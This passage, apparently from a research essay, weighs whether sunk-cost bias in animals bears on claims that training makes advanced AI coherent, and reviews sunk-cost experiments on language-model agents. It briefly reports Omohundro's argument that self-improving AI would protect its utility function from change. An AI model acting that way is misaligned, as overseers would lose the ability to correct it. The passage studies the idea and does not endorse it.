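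In Eswaran and Neary's other model, which involves no rival, someone has put work into a project when a tempting alternative appears. An impulsive part of the brain undervalues the project's delayed reward. On its own, this would make the person abandon good projects too often. Underestimating the remaining effort makes them persist more, which raises their fitness on average. Because this error partly offsets the first, a mutation that removed only the underestimate would lower average fitness. The bias varies with the amount invested, but not in a consistent direction, and in the paper's worked example it first grows and then shrinks as the investment increases.

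The same paper mentions an earlier proposal by Baliga and Ely, in which people forget why they started a project and use the amount they have spent on it as a clue to its value. A forward-looking agent with a poor memory could therefore sensibly consider past spending. This would be a poor explanation for the behavior of rodents in Restaurant Row, which already know the remaining delay and the food on offer.

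### How small a loss selection can remove

A bias that brings no benefit may still persist if it lowers reproductive success only slightly, because chance also affects which genes reach the next generation. The resulting random change, called genetic drift, is stronger in small populations. Geneticists measure a population's exposure to drift by its effective size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population in which drift would be equally strong. Ne is usually smaller than the number of animals alive, because some never breed and others leave many offspring.

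Let s be the fractional difference in fitness between two heritable rules. As a rough guide, drift overwhelms selection when s is smaller than

1 / (2Ne).

For an effective population of 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%. The imaginary rat that lost one unit in every 50 foraging choices gave up about 0.25% of its food. If its number of offspring fell in the same proportion, s would be 0.25%, which is 50 times the threshold, so selection could act against a very slight sunk-cost bias in a population of that size. In an effective population of only 200, the threshold is 0.25%, and luck would matter about as much as selection.

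Lost food may also have little effect on reproduction. If a rat can make up a missed pellet later in the day, the percentage drop in its number of offspring might be only one-fiftieth of the percentage of food lost. In that case s is 0.00005, which is the threshold for the population of 10,000.

A better rule may fail to spread even above the threshold. In a large population, a new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of eventually taking over, since most new mutations are lost by chance while they are still rare. With an advantage of 0.25%, the chance is about one in 200 each time the mutation arises. A successful mutation would need roughly 8,000 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, and the bias would have to keep reducing fitness throughout that time.

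None of this can happen unless a better rule exists as a heritable variant and its benefits to fitness outweigh its drawbacks. In Higginson and colleagues' model, full learning improves winter survival by 0.04 percentage points under the standard settings. If about 60% of the animals survive, that is a relative advantage of about 0.07%, or 13 times the drift threshold for an effective population of 10,000. Selection would favor full learning if it had no drawbacks, but a larger brain that reduced survival by 0.05 percentage points would outweigh the advantage. Higginson and colleagues note that nobody can yet measure how much such mental mechanisms reduce fitness, so they had to assume values in order to predict which strategy would evolve.

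Ignoring sunk costs may have drawbacks of its own. The pigeons that learned to quit after the right training show that their brains could already carry out the better policy on at least some schedules, once they had experience of quitting. A heritable improvement might therefore have to make birds explore more, which takes time and energy. Many genes are also likely to affect persistence, so new mutations might keep reintroducing small errors as fast as selection removed them. Fawcett and colleagues accept constraints of this kind as alternatives to their own explanation, along with the possibility that the errors do little harm.

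No study appears to have measured how many offspring an animal loses because of sunk-cost bias. The laboratory experiments measured pecks, seconds and pellets. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, which examined a different bias, calls for research on whether such biases occur in wild populations and how much they affect fitness.

Measuring this disadvantage directly would be extremely difficult. If the standard deviation in number of offspring equals the average, researchers would need more than a million animals in each group to detect a 0.25% difference between those with the bias and those without it. Selection can therefore remove a bias whose disadvantage is too small for any field study to detect, so failing to find a disadvantage would be weak evidence that the bias is harmless.

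Experimental evolution is more practical. Fawcett and colleagues propose testing their hypotheses on fruit flies, nematode worms and other animals with short generations. To study sunk-cost bias, researchers could keep some populations in conditions where persistence after investment wastes food needed for breeding, and others where it does no harm. If the first group became less persistent over many generations, the bias would be heritable and harmful enough for selection to reduce. If nothing changed, the researchers would need to check whether the animals had started with any heritable variation in persistence.

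## Whether natural selection is a fair test of claims about AI

A sunk-cost bias that clearly reduced an animal's number of offspring would be evidence against a claim about AI only if natural selection resembles the process that shapes AI systems. Writers on both sides of the coherence dispute appeal to evolution, but they disagree about which of its features carry over to AI.

### The case from animals

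*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, asks why animals and people, after so much selection, don't act on a single fixed utility function. DragonGod thinks their values are instead "contextual influences on decision making". The idea comes from shard theory, a proposal about how learning produces values. When a way of acting brings a reward, the learner becomes more likely to act that way in similar circumstances. The learner ends up with a collection of tendencies, each active in its own setting, and no overall ranking of outcomes. DragonGod suspects that natural selection and AI training both produce agents of this kind, and that strong coherence may be "anti-natural".

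Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolution did not give organisms a single utility function. It gave them many internal mechanisms, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, that reject a bad action before it kills the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Selectors that evolved later tend to work further in advance, so an animal can avoid a thorny bush without first feeling the thorns. Heylighen also argues that no physically possible computer could evaluate a complete utility function for the real world.

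Both arguments describe how animals decide, but coherence depends on what they choose. A bird with separate mechanisms for hunger and danger could still trade food against risk at a steady rate, so its choices would fit a utility function that it never computes. DragonGod's main evidence is that mammals value play and friendship for their own sake. This shows only that selection gave them goals other than fitness, and those goals could still be consistent. The case therefore needs examples of inconsistent choice. The starlings that leaned toward a longer delay for the same food are one example, although their loss was small. The mice in Restaurant Row would be another if attrition bias doesn't explain their behavior.

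Greater intelligence may not make an agent more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observes that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet "pursue inconsistent and non-static goals". In his accompanying survey of experts, more intelligent entities tended to get lower ratings for coherence, with a single ant and a human at opposite ends. But an animal can look coherent because nobody has tested it outside its usual surroundings. An ant has few options, and a routine that looks like devotion to the queen might stop working if someone moved the ant elsewhere.

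### Replies to the case

In the discussion under DragonGod's post, one commenter who expects strongly coherent AI argues that animals never became coherent because selection fits most species to a local environment. In this account, humans are the first species to reach the point of building something more coherent than themselves. The commenter suggests that people might have become coherent given another million years or two to adapt to industrial society. This explanation may be true, but no observation of animals could count against it.

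Omohundro argues that evolution selects only against weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, whereas a self-improving AI would examine its own design for "all possible vulnerabilities" and would have a reason to remove each one if doing so didn't use too many resources. On this view, if no competitor benefits when a rat waits extra seconds, we can infer little about such an AI from the habit's survival.

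This overstates the limits of evolution, because an animal that wastes time can leave fewer offspring even if no rival gains. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates this with imaginary replicators that have random reflexes. In a world of lifeless matter, incoherent replicators lose resources only when they happen to meet a situation that exposes the flaw. Once coherent replicators exist, they add to this selection pressure by looking for incoherent ones and exploiting them.

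An agent that competitors could exploit in theory may still lose little in practice. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, note that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but generally don't lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI that limited its losses equally well would have only a weak incentive to become fully rational. It might also see full rationality as dangerous, since a utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out.

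An AI could stop counting time already spent without adopting a complete utility function, so that danger is a poor reason to keep a sunk-cost bias. A better reason is that the loss is small, since an AI that lost as little as the imaginary rat did might have more urgent faults to repair. Whether it ever corrected the bias would depend on how easily it could find the cause.

Armstrong and his co-authors also offer humans as possible counterexamples to Omohundro, since some people give up mental ability for other pleasures. A commenter objects that such people are trading something useful for something they want, as a rational agent would. An animal that gives up food may be doing the same.

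Yudkowsky's argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* is already compatible with sunk-cost behavior in animals. He allows that an optimization process may overlook some incoherences, and sunk-cost sensitivity could be one of them if natural conditions rarely penalize it. Rats can't redesign themselves, so their behavior doesn't test his further condition that the agent's own self-correction must also leave the flaw in place.

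If a defender can classify every surviving incoherence as overlooked or harmless after biologists discover it, the argument yields no predictions about animals. To make it testable, the defender would have to say in advance which errors a given pressure should fail to remove. Yudkowsky himself writes that the coherence of advanced agents should not be a "load bearing premise" of a safe way to develop AI unless there are other safeguards. He has also put the probability that a sufficiently powerful agent will have undergone strong, general optimization at 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the argument doesn't apply.

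A reader replying to Thornley takes animals as evidence for coherence. The reader concluded from experiments on bee learning and cuttlefish cognition that memory evolves because it lets an animal learn to make better choices within its lifetime. On this view, minds originally evolved to approximate something like coherence without using too many resources. The reader also doubts that Thornley's rule for avoiding dominated strategies would work among predators, since a sheep can't simply refuse to be eaten by a wolf.

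Learning does improve animals' choices, as it did for the pigeons that learned to quit. But it also produced the starlings' preference for the slower key, and it led cuttlefish to choose one shrimp over two. These cases are evidence that animals get better at what they have practiced, which is not enough to make their choices consistent across situations.

Grace's position fits this mixed record. She treats coherence as a pressure that could act in three ways: an agent may reform its own preferences, the process that creates agents may favor coherent ones, or coherent agents may win in competition. Animal behavior is mainly evidence about the last two. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

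She also explains why humans' slow progress is a poor guide to AI. Computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years, and how hard reform is depends on the machinery available for it. Other pressures may have favored apparent incoherence. For example, hypocrisy may benefit social animals.

Recent defenses of coherence are similarly moderate. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) writes that competition may over time select for agents well described as maximizing an objective. He adds that reinforcement learning, now the dominant way to train AI agents, gives training an explicit objective by scoring actions with a numerical reward. But he considers the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, and notes that trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal.

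### What selection and training change

Most AI systems learn by gradient descent. A computer measures the system's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each of its adjustable numbers, or weights, would affect that error, and then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

Δw = −η ∇L

Here w is the list of weights, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a standard equation in evolutionary biology, published by Russell Lande in the 1970s, has the same form:

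Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

In this equation, z̄ is the list of a population's average traits and W̄ is its average fitness. The matrix G, which takes the place of η, records how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together.

G can keep a sunk-cost bias alive. Suppose persistence after investment has a heritable variance of 0.10, and that it shares a covariance of 0.08 with general patience because some genes affect both. If selection acts against the bias with a strength of 0.2 and in favor of patience with a strength of 0.3, the average bias changes in one generation by

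0.10 × (−0.2) + 0.08 × 0.3 = +0.004.

The sunk-cost bias grows even though selection opposes it. Like genes, weights in a neural network affect many behaviors, but there are far more weights than genes, and gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the error.

Natural selection also works less directly than gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and must produce an entire brain. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) adds that evolution shapes a general type of organism, whereas a training run shapes the actual AI. Gradient descent can therefore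 correct a sunk-cost error more precisely, so the error is less likely in situations that training covers.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favors simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent, which can store huge numbers of separate patterns. With this extra capacity, a trained system might learn to ignore sunk costs in each familiar task without learning a general rule, and then commit the sunk-cost error in a new task.

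Learning within an animal's lifetime may be a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is. In the discussion of *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, the researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for this kind of learning. On that view, biases that animals acquire through experience, such as any that a pigeon learns while pecking keys in an experiment, are better evidence about AI than biases they are born with.

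### How much feedback each process gets

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, selection on our ancestors could accumulate only a few bits of information per generation. A useful mutation can take thousands of generations to spread. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a correction to billions or trillions of weights for each batch of text. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* infers that training should be much more efficient than natural selection at removing unwanted behavior.

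Dense feedback reduces sunk-cost behavior only if it penalizes that behavior. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people often write about persisting with a project because they have already put so much into it. A model that predicts such passages correctly gets a better score, so dense feedback at this stage makes sunk-cost reasoning more likely.

Reinforcement learning can then weaken the pattern if wasted effort lowers the score. But if the only reward is for finishing a long task, the system learns to persist, as Navarro and Fantino's pigeons may have done. *Agency and Coherence* also points out that most AI systems train alone, without rivals that search for their weaknesses, so they face less pressure to become coherent.

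### The cost of computing a better choice

An agent can easily ignore sunk costs when it knows how much more effort a task will take. Otherwise it has to forecast that effort, and using past effort as a rough guide may be easier.

A comment under *Agency and Coherence* uses a race between two agents to show when such a shortcut could help. One agent never makes an incoherent move and takes 1 unit of time per step. The other makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins only when it makes none. Its chance of winning a race of n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50.5% at 68 steps and just under 50% at 69, so the slower agent is more likely to win any race longer than 68 steps.

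Sunk-cost errors are usually less serious than that. If the imaginary rat made one mistake per 100 choices, it would lose only about 0.125% of its food, so a shortcut that saved 1% of the time would be worthwhile over any number of choices. The commenter adds that the calculation changes once coherent agents can exploit the mistakes.

When a task specifies how much work remains, this kind of bias is less likely in an AI than in an animal, because a computer can store that number exactly and retrieve it with very little computation. In open-ended work, such as a research project that may never succeed, nobody can provide the number. Forecasting it takes time and computation, which makes an AI more likely to rely on past effort instead, just as the difficulty of forecasting does for animals. A language model can improve its forecast by writing out its reasoning, but that also takes time.

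### How closely training matches later use

Laboratory tests often place animals in conditions their ancestors never met, whereas AI developers can choose training conditions to match later use. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding, in which people decided which behavior to favor. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reach a similar view while disputing a prediction that selection will make AI selfish. They argue that AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution because people direct it with foresight, make large changes at once, and copy improvements between lines of systems.

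Developers' foresight matters for sunk costs because the bias is well known. Developers who found it in one model could write tasks that penalize it and train every later model on them, whereas rats get no such help. Sunk-cost sensitivity becomes less likely when developers do this and the tasks resemble real use.

But developers may also create the bias without intending to. Many training tasks have a solution, so a system that keeps trying will often succeed, but some tasks that users later give it may have none. Watzek and Brosnan's monkeys went through a similar change between training and the test. This kind of mismatch makes sunk-cost sensitivity more likely.

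### Whether the agent can revise itself

Omohundro's hypothetical AI could rewrite the way it learns, whereas a rat can only learn from experiences such as a wait that wasn't worthwhile. This ability would make sunk-cost bias less likely if the AI regarded the bias as a mistake. But Omohundro also argues that such systems will protect their utility functions from change. A system that valued finishing things as an end in itself would therefore keep that value, and might strengthen the habits that serve it.

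DragonGod doubts that an agent with context-dependent values would choose to become a utility maximizer, and asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into one. A commenter offers a middle position, in which agents resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about without adopting one utility function for everything. An agent could plausibly correct a sunk-cost error in this limited way.

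Current language models have less freedom to revise themselves than Omohundro imagined. As Heylighen notes, their weights are fixed after training, so what a user writes doesn't change them. The model instead receives the earlier conversation again as part of its input. During a long task, it may have a full record of the effort it has already made but no way to learn permanently from having persisted too long. This makes the bias more likely to last until developers train the next version.

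### How far to update

The claim is that strong training will rid advanced AI of predictable, damaging sunk-cost errors. Suppose a reader initially gives this claim a 50% chance of being true, then learns that selection has not removed a sunk-cost bias that lowers some animals' fitness.

The size of the update depends on whether selection is a fair test. In that case, suppose such a bias would survive in animals with a probability of 10% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. If selection isn't a fair test, suppose the probability is 30% either way. Given the differences between selection and training, the reader might put the chance of a fair test at one in four. The probability of the finding is then

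if the claim is true: 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25

if the claim is false: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.35

and the reader's confidence in the claim falls from 50% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.35), or about 42%. A reader who was certain that the test was fair would fall to 17%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why even the most damaging reading of the animal evidence should cause only a modest change of mind. Nobody has yet shown that this reading is correct, so the actual update should be smaller.

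If attrition bias explains the animal results, they are not a counterexample to the claim. With the same numbers, learning that animals have no harmful sunk-cost bias would raise confidence in the claim from 50% to about 54%. Showing that one experiment was flawed would be weaker evidence, because animals might still have a bias that nobody has properly tested for.

If hunger or some other internal state made the animals' choices coherent, at most the same small increase would follow. This reading also implies that a test of an AI has to hold the benefits of earlier work constant, because a system that continues a half-finished task may have learned something useful or produced work that makes the rest easier.

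A real bias that does no damage shouldn't change confidence in the claim much, since Yudkowsky's argument exempts such cases.

If animals are following a rule that is good on average, that has a larger effect, but on a different prediction, which is that an advanced AI will look coherent in any test a person can devise. Gradient descent can't distinguish between two rules that behave identically on every training example, just as selection can't distinguish between rules that behave identically in every case it acts on. This problem doesn't depend on genes, generations or the amount of feedback, so it applies to AI better than any other lesson from the animals. A reader who gave the prediction of coherence a 50% chance might reasonably lower it to 40%, and further for tests that differ greatly from the training.

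Direct tests of AI systems should count for more than any of these inferences. *The evolution argument sucks* compares drawing conclusions about AI from evolution to estimating a particular war's casualties from the average of past wars while ignoring what is known about that war. Its author argues that broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

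## Sunk-cost tests on trained AI systems

In Restaurant Row, the animals decided how long to wait, which left the results open to attrition bias. Researchers have more control over a language model because they can write a record of past work, put it in the model's input and see what the model does next. Xiao and Yu (2026) used this method in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* to test whether AI agents abandon an unproductive line of search.

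### Search agents with dead-end work behind them

Xiao and Yu built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with a question that takes four documents to answer. One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct route runs from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally to the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories. Another route, through the organizing committee, leads to Ilsa Kalvane and a firm called Meridian Analytics instead of the answer.

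Each agent had 12 steps to search the collection by keyword or open documents. Some agents started with no search record, some with a record of ten searches along the dead end, and some with a record of ten searches that found only irrelevant documents. The two records had the same format and nearly the same length, so input length can't explain a difference between the agents that received them. An agent counted as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right route.

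All nine models in this comparison always switched when they started fresh. The table shows how often they switched after each kind of record.

| Model | After irrelevant work | After dead-end work | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
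| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, irrelevant work reduced switching by 13 points and dead-end work reduced it by another 63.5. Switching was already much lower after two dead-end steps. In the other models, it fell less or not at all as the record grew from two steps to ten.

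These figures are no evidence that stronger models persist less. Among the four Claude models, the most capable, Opus 5, had the largest drop. MiniMax M2.5's perfect score does not mean that it resists bias in general. It was the most affected of all ten models in a separate test of whether the first search result sways an agent's answer, adopting the wrong answer 66 points more often when a document supporting that answer came first.

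### Whether past effort caused the persistence

The comparison comes close to the basic test for sunk costs. Both groups of agents had the same documents and the same 12 steps left, and continuing along the dead end could not produce the answer. But both records contained the same amount of past work, and differed in where that work had gone and therefore in what the agents had read.

An agent that has read about Meridian Analytics may take it for the answer and stop searching, which counts as a failure to switch. That agent has misjudged the evidence, regardless of how much weight it gives to past effort. The prompt's instruction after the record, to continue from where the agent had left off, may also have contributed. An agent following this instruction had a line of search to continue after the dead-end work, but not after the ten irrelevant searches.

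Language models also tend to repeat text that is already in their input. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. When an agent issues a command that fails, its software normally adds the command and the error message to the model's input. The probability of issuing the failed command, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward.

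To find the cause, Gumaan also tested a record in which a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. If P is the probability of writing the failed command, the total change splits into two parts:

log P(after error) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral reply) − log P(before)] + [log P(after error) − log P(after neutral reply)]

The first bracket measures the effect of having the command in the record, which accounted for 83% of the increase. The second measures the effect of learning that the command failed. An instruction not to repeat the command didn't help, but replacing the command's exact wording with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

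This explanation doesn't involve sunk cost. It may not apply to Xiao and Yu's study, where the models are far larger and follow the same trail rather than repeat the same command. Researchers could test this by replacing the dead-end searches with a statement that the agent had made ten searches along an unsuccessful route, leaving out the names that appeared in them. If the agents then switched freely, the wording of the record would be the likely cause of their earlier persistence. If they still persisted, past effort would be a more likely cause.

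In another wording change, Xiao and Yu summarized the dead-end searches in a list and told some agents that they had done the work themselves and others that a previous assistant had done it. They detected no difference in switching in any of the ten models. For Qwen3-Next, the estimate was 8 points less switching after someone else's work, the opposite of the expected direction. These results count against the idea that the agents protect a personal investment.

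For some models, however, the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. The difference was exactly zero for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with intervals of about 2 points either way. We would expect this if nearly every agent switched under both wordings.

In an exploratory version, the agents did the work themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches toward the dead end and then returned normal results. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs lasted long enough to reach a normal search, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's. Among the runs that reached one, the share that switched ranged from 49% for Haiku 4.5 to 99% for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of 25, but those runs may differ from the many that ended earlier, so its result is again subject to attrition bias.

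### Written scenarios and investment decisions

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read about a failing project, with or without a sentence about past investment, and decided whether to continue it. Bose ran 12 versions of the test, varying the model's assigned personality, whether the content was familiar or invented, and whether the prompt named the sunk-cost effect. The sentence about past investment made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

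Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model only had to act on that comparison, whereas Xiao and Yu's agents had to discover that their route no longer worked. Similarly, all four of Navarro and Fantino's pigeons quit when a color change marked the right moment to do so, but three persisted when there was no color change.

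Naming the sunk-cost effect in the prompt didn't change the model's behavior. In a test of conformity, by contrast, naming the classic experiment raised the same model's rate of agreement with a wrong majority from 0% to 83%. The model therefore doesn't act out every bias it can recognize. Naming the sunk-cost effect may have made no difference because texts about sunk costs usually advise readers to ignore them.

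Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a two-stage investment task that psychologists have long used with people. Either the model or a predecessor put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. The model then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. After poor results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People do the opposite, investing most when they are responsible for the failing choice.

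Barkett and colleagues found much more persistence in two other settings, but neither isolates the effect of past cost. In one setting, two copies of the model discussed the decision. They favored the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one had the final say. The published averages are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but it reports 0.487.

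In the other setting, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. Supporting the division could protect the executive's future income, and there was no comparison group in which the model played the same executive without the long history of support.

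A model can also persist too long when the prompt states its current position exactly. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models play a 300-round fishing game. In each round, the model chose one of three sea animals, each available in a different quantity. Filling a net with 33 units of one animal earned a point, but changing to another animal emptied the net. Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be than staying before a player was equally likely to do either. The best possible player would score 0 on this measure.

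People's excess persistence averaged 3.17, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.67 for Qwen3 32B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model specially trained on psychology experiments, scored −1.68, meaning it switched too readily. GPT-5 probably lost some points by persisting too long. It filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 39.0 for Gemini, although it was nearly as good as Gemini at choosing the best alternative when it did switch.

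The contents of the net reduce the amount the player still has to collect, so they are not a sunk cost. The calculation allows for this, so a score above 0 shows too much persistence. The player could be overvaluing progress, forecasting later offers poorly, or repeating the last choice out of habit. A small change would test for sunk costs by comparing two players who each have 20 units of crab in the net, the same offers and the same number of rounds left, but who took different numbers of rounds to collect the crab, such as three and eight.

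### The "sunk cost fallacy" in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, each a single run through a task. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses "sunk cost fallacy" for an agent's tendency to run an episode to its end even when it is going badly. But the standard agents in the paper's experiments have no way to end an episode, so their continuing is not evidence about how they value time already spent.

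These agents are also designed to choose each action from the current state alone, so effort they have already spent can't affect their choices unless the state records it.

Liu and colleagues' remedy allows the agent to stop. At step i, the agent estimates Q, the future reward it can expect. In the usual case, where the threshold is positive, it ends the episode if

Qᵢ < wᵢ × median of Q at step i in recent episodes

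The weight wᵢ is smaller when the agent still has much to learn from its situation, so the agent is less likely to stop there. In mazes with long unproductive branches, agents with this rule learned much faster than agents without it.

The improvement shows that poor episodes waste training time, but it doesn't show that the original agents valued past cost, because the new rule works by comparing estimates of future reward. Liu and colleagues call the fallacy "inherent" in standard deep reinforcement learning, but also write that running every episode to the end "gives the impression" of an agent fixated on past costs. Testing that impression would require an agent that can end an episode early and remember its past. The test would compare its choices in the same state after a short history and after a long one.

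### Coherence and capability

Sunk-cost sensitivity is only one form of incoherence. If optimization removes incoherence in general, more capable models should be more coherent overall. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey suggested the opposite, but it collected opinions. One group of people ranked various entities by intelligence, a separate group ranked them by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

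Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with measurements. They put the same questions to a model many times and divided its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. Their measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

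Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 25%. A larger one has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 67%. The larger model makes far fewer errors and gives steadier answers, but counts as more incoherent.

In tests on science questions, programming and safety, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

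This measure reveals little about whether an agent pursues its goals consistently. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent. The measure would also miss a sunk-cost bias if the agent made the same mistake every time, because there would be no variance.

Studies of stated preferences find more consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their choices fitted a single utility function better. The chance of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

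Newer work supports this result but also shows its limits. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of the choices of seven more recent models predicted 94.4% of their other choices on average, but the main finding is a gap between those utilities and what the models do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely satisfy the axioms of utility theory but do worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a decoy should not change the choice between two other options. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this principle in starlings.

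A model can rank outcomes consistently and still perform inconsistently. Studies of rankings and studies of performance don't vary how much the model has already spent, so they can't show whether past spending affects its choices. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and still continue a failing search for too long.

### Separating optimization from imitation

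Language models learn from human writing before they learn from reward. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may pick up human reasoning shortcuts along with the language. The researchers tested three models on judgment biases, including sunk cost. Wording meant to trigger a bias shifted the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average, but these figures combine sunk cost with three other biases.

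Sunk-cost tests are hard to interpret when a model has learned from human writing. The model may honor sunk costs because it is copying people, or ignore them because it is repeating advice from economics textbooks, so neither result alone shows that reward-based training produces or removes the bias.

Developers could partly separate the effects of training text and reward on sunk-cost bias by testing one model repeatedly during its training. They would test it first after it had learned to predict text, and again after successive stages of reinforcement learning. They could also train two copies from the same starting point, penalizing wasted steps in one and rewarding only finished tasks in the other. If the bias shrank in the first copy and grew in the second, the reward would be responsible, because both had learned from the same text.

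One experiment by Hägele and colleagues used no human text. They trained small networks to reproduce the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. The networks still learned by imitation and received no reward for reaching the lowest point.

### A clean test

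A better test would use an agent that learns only from reward. It could forage in a simulated version of Restaurant Row and observe everything that affects its future, including the seconds left in the current wait, its energy reserves and the time left in the session. Because the researchers would set the reward, they could measure exactly how much reward the agent lost by staying.

The agent needs a memory, because an agent that cannot respond to the past would pass the test automatically. A recurrent neural network carries information from one step to the next, so it could track time already spent. Training would then determine whether that information affected the agent's choices.

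In the test, a gate would hold the agent at the feeder for 5 or 15 seconds, as in the experiment suggested for mice, leaving 10 seconds to wait. But the countdown would not have to jump, because the full delay, chosen at random, would be 15 seconds with the shorter hold and 25 with the longer one. In the longer trial, the agent would start 10 seconds earlier in the session and with slightly more energy, so that it would face the same future in both trials when the gate opened. Researchers could also run exact copies of the same network through both trials, which is impossible with a rat.

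With the invented values used for the rats, staying for the last 10 seconds is worth 7 units and leaving is worth 8. If the agent stayed in 20% of trials after the short hold and 30% after the long one, the bias would reduce its payoff by an average of 0.1 units per trial. About 1,100 trials with each hold would usually be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in how often the agent stayed. But repeated trials with one network provide evidence only about that network. To learn about the effects of training, researchers would have to train many networks from different random starting weights.

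Researchers could then compare several kinds of training. Some networks would see the countdown from the beginning and lose reward whenever they waited too long. If optimization removes sunk-cost behavior, the difference between the two holds should shrink toward zero as these networks train. Other networks would first learn without a countdown, in a world where a long wait usually meant that food was near, and get the countdown only later. If time already spent still influenced them, they would be applying a rule that had worked well during training. A final group would first learn to copy choices that honored sunk costs and then learn from reward. Of the three, this training is the closest to how a language model learns.
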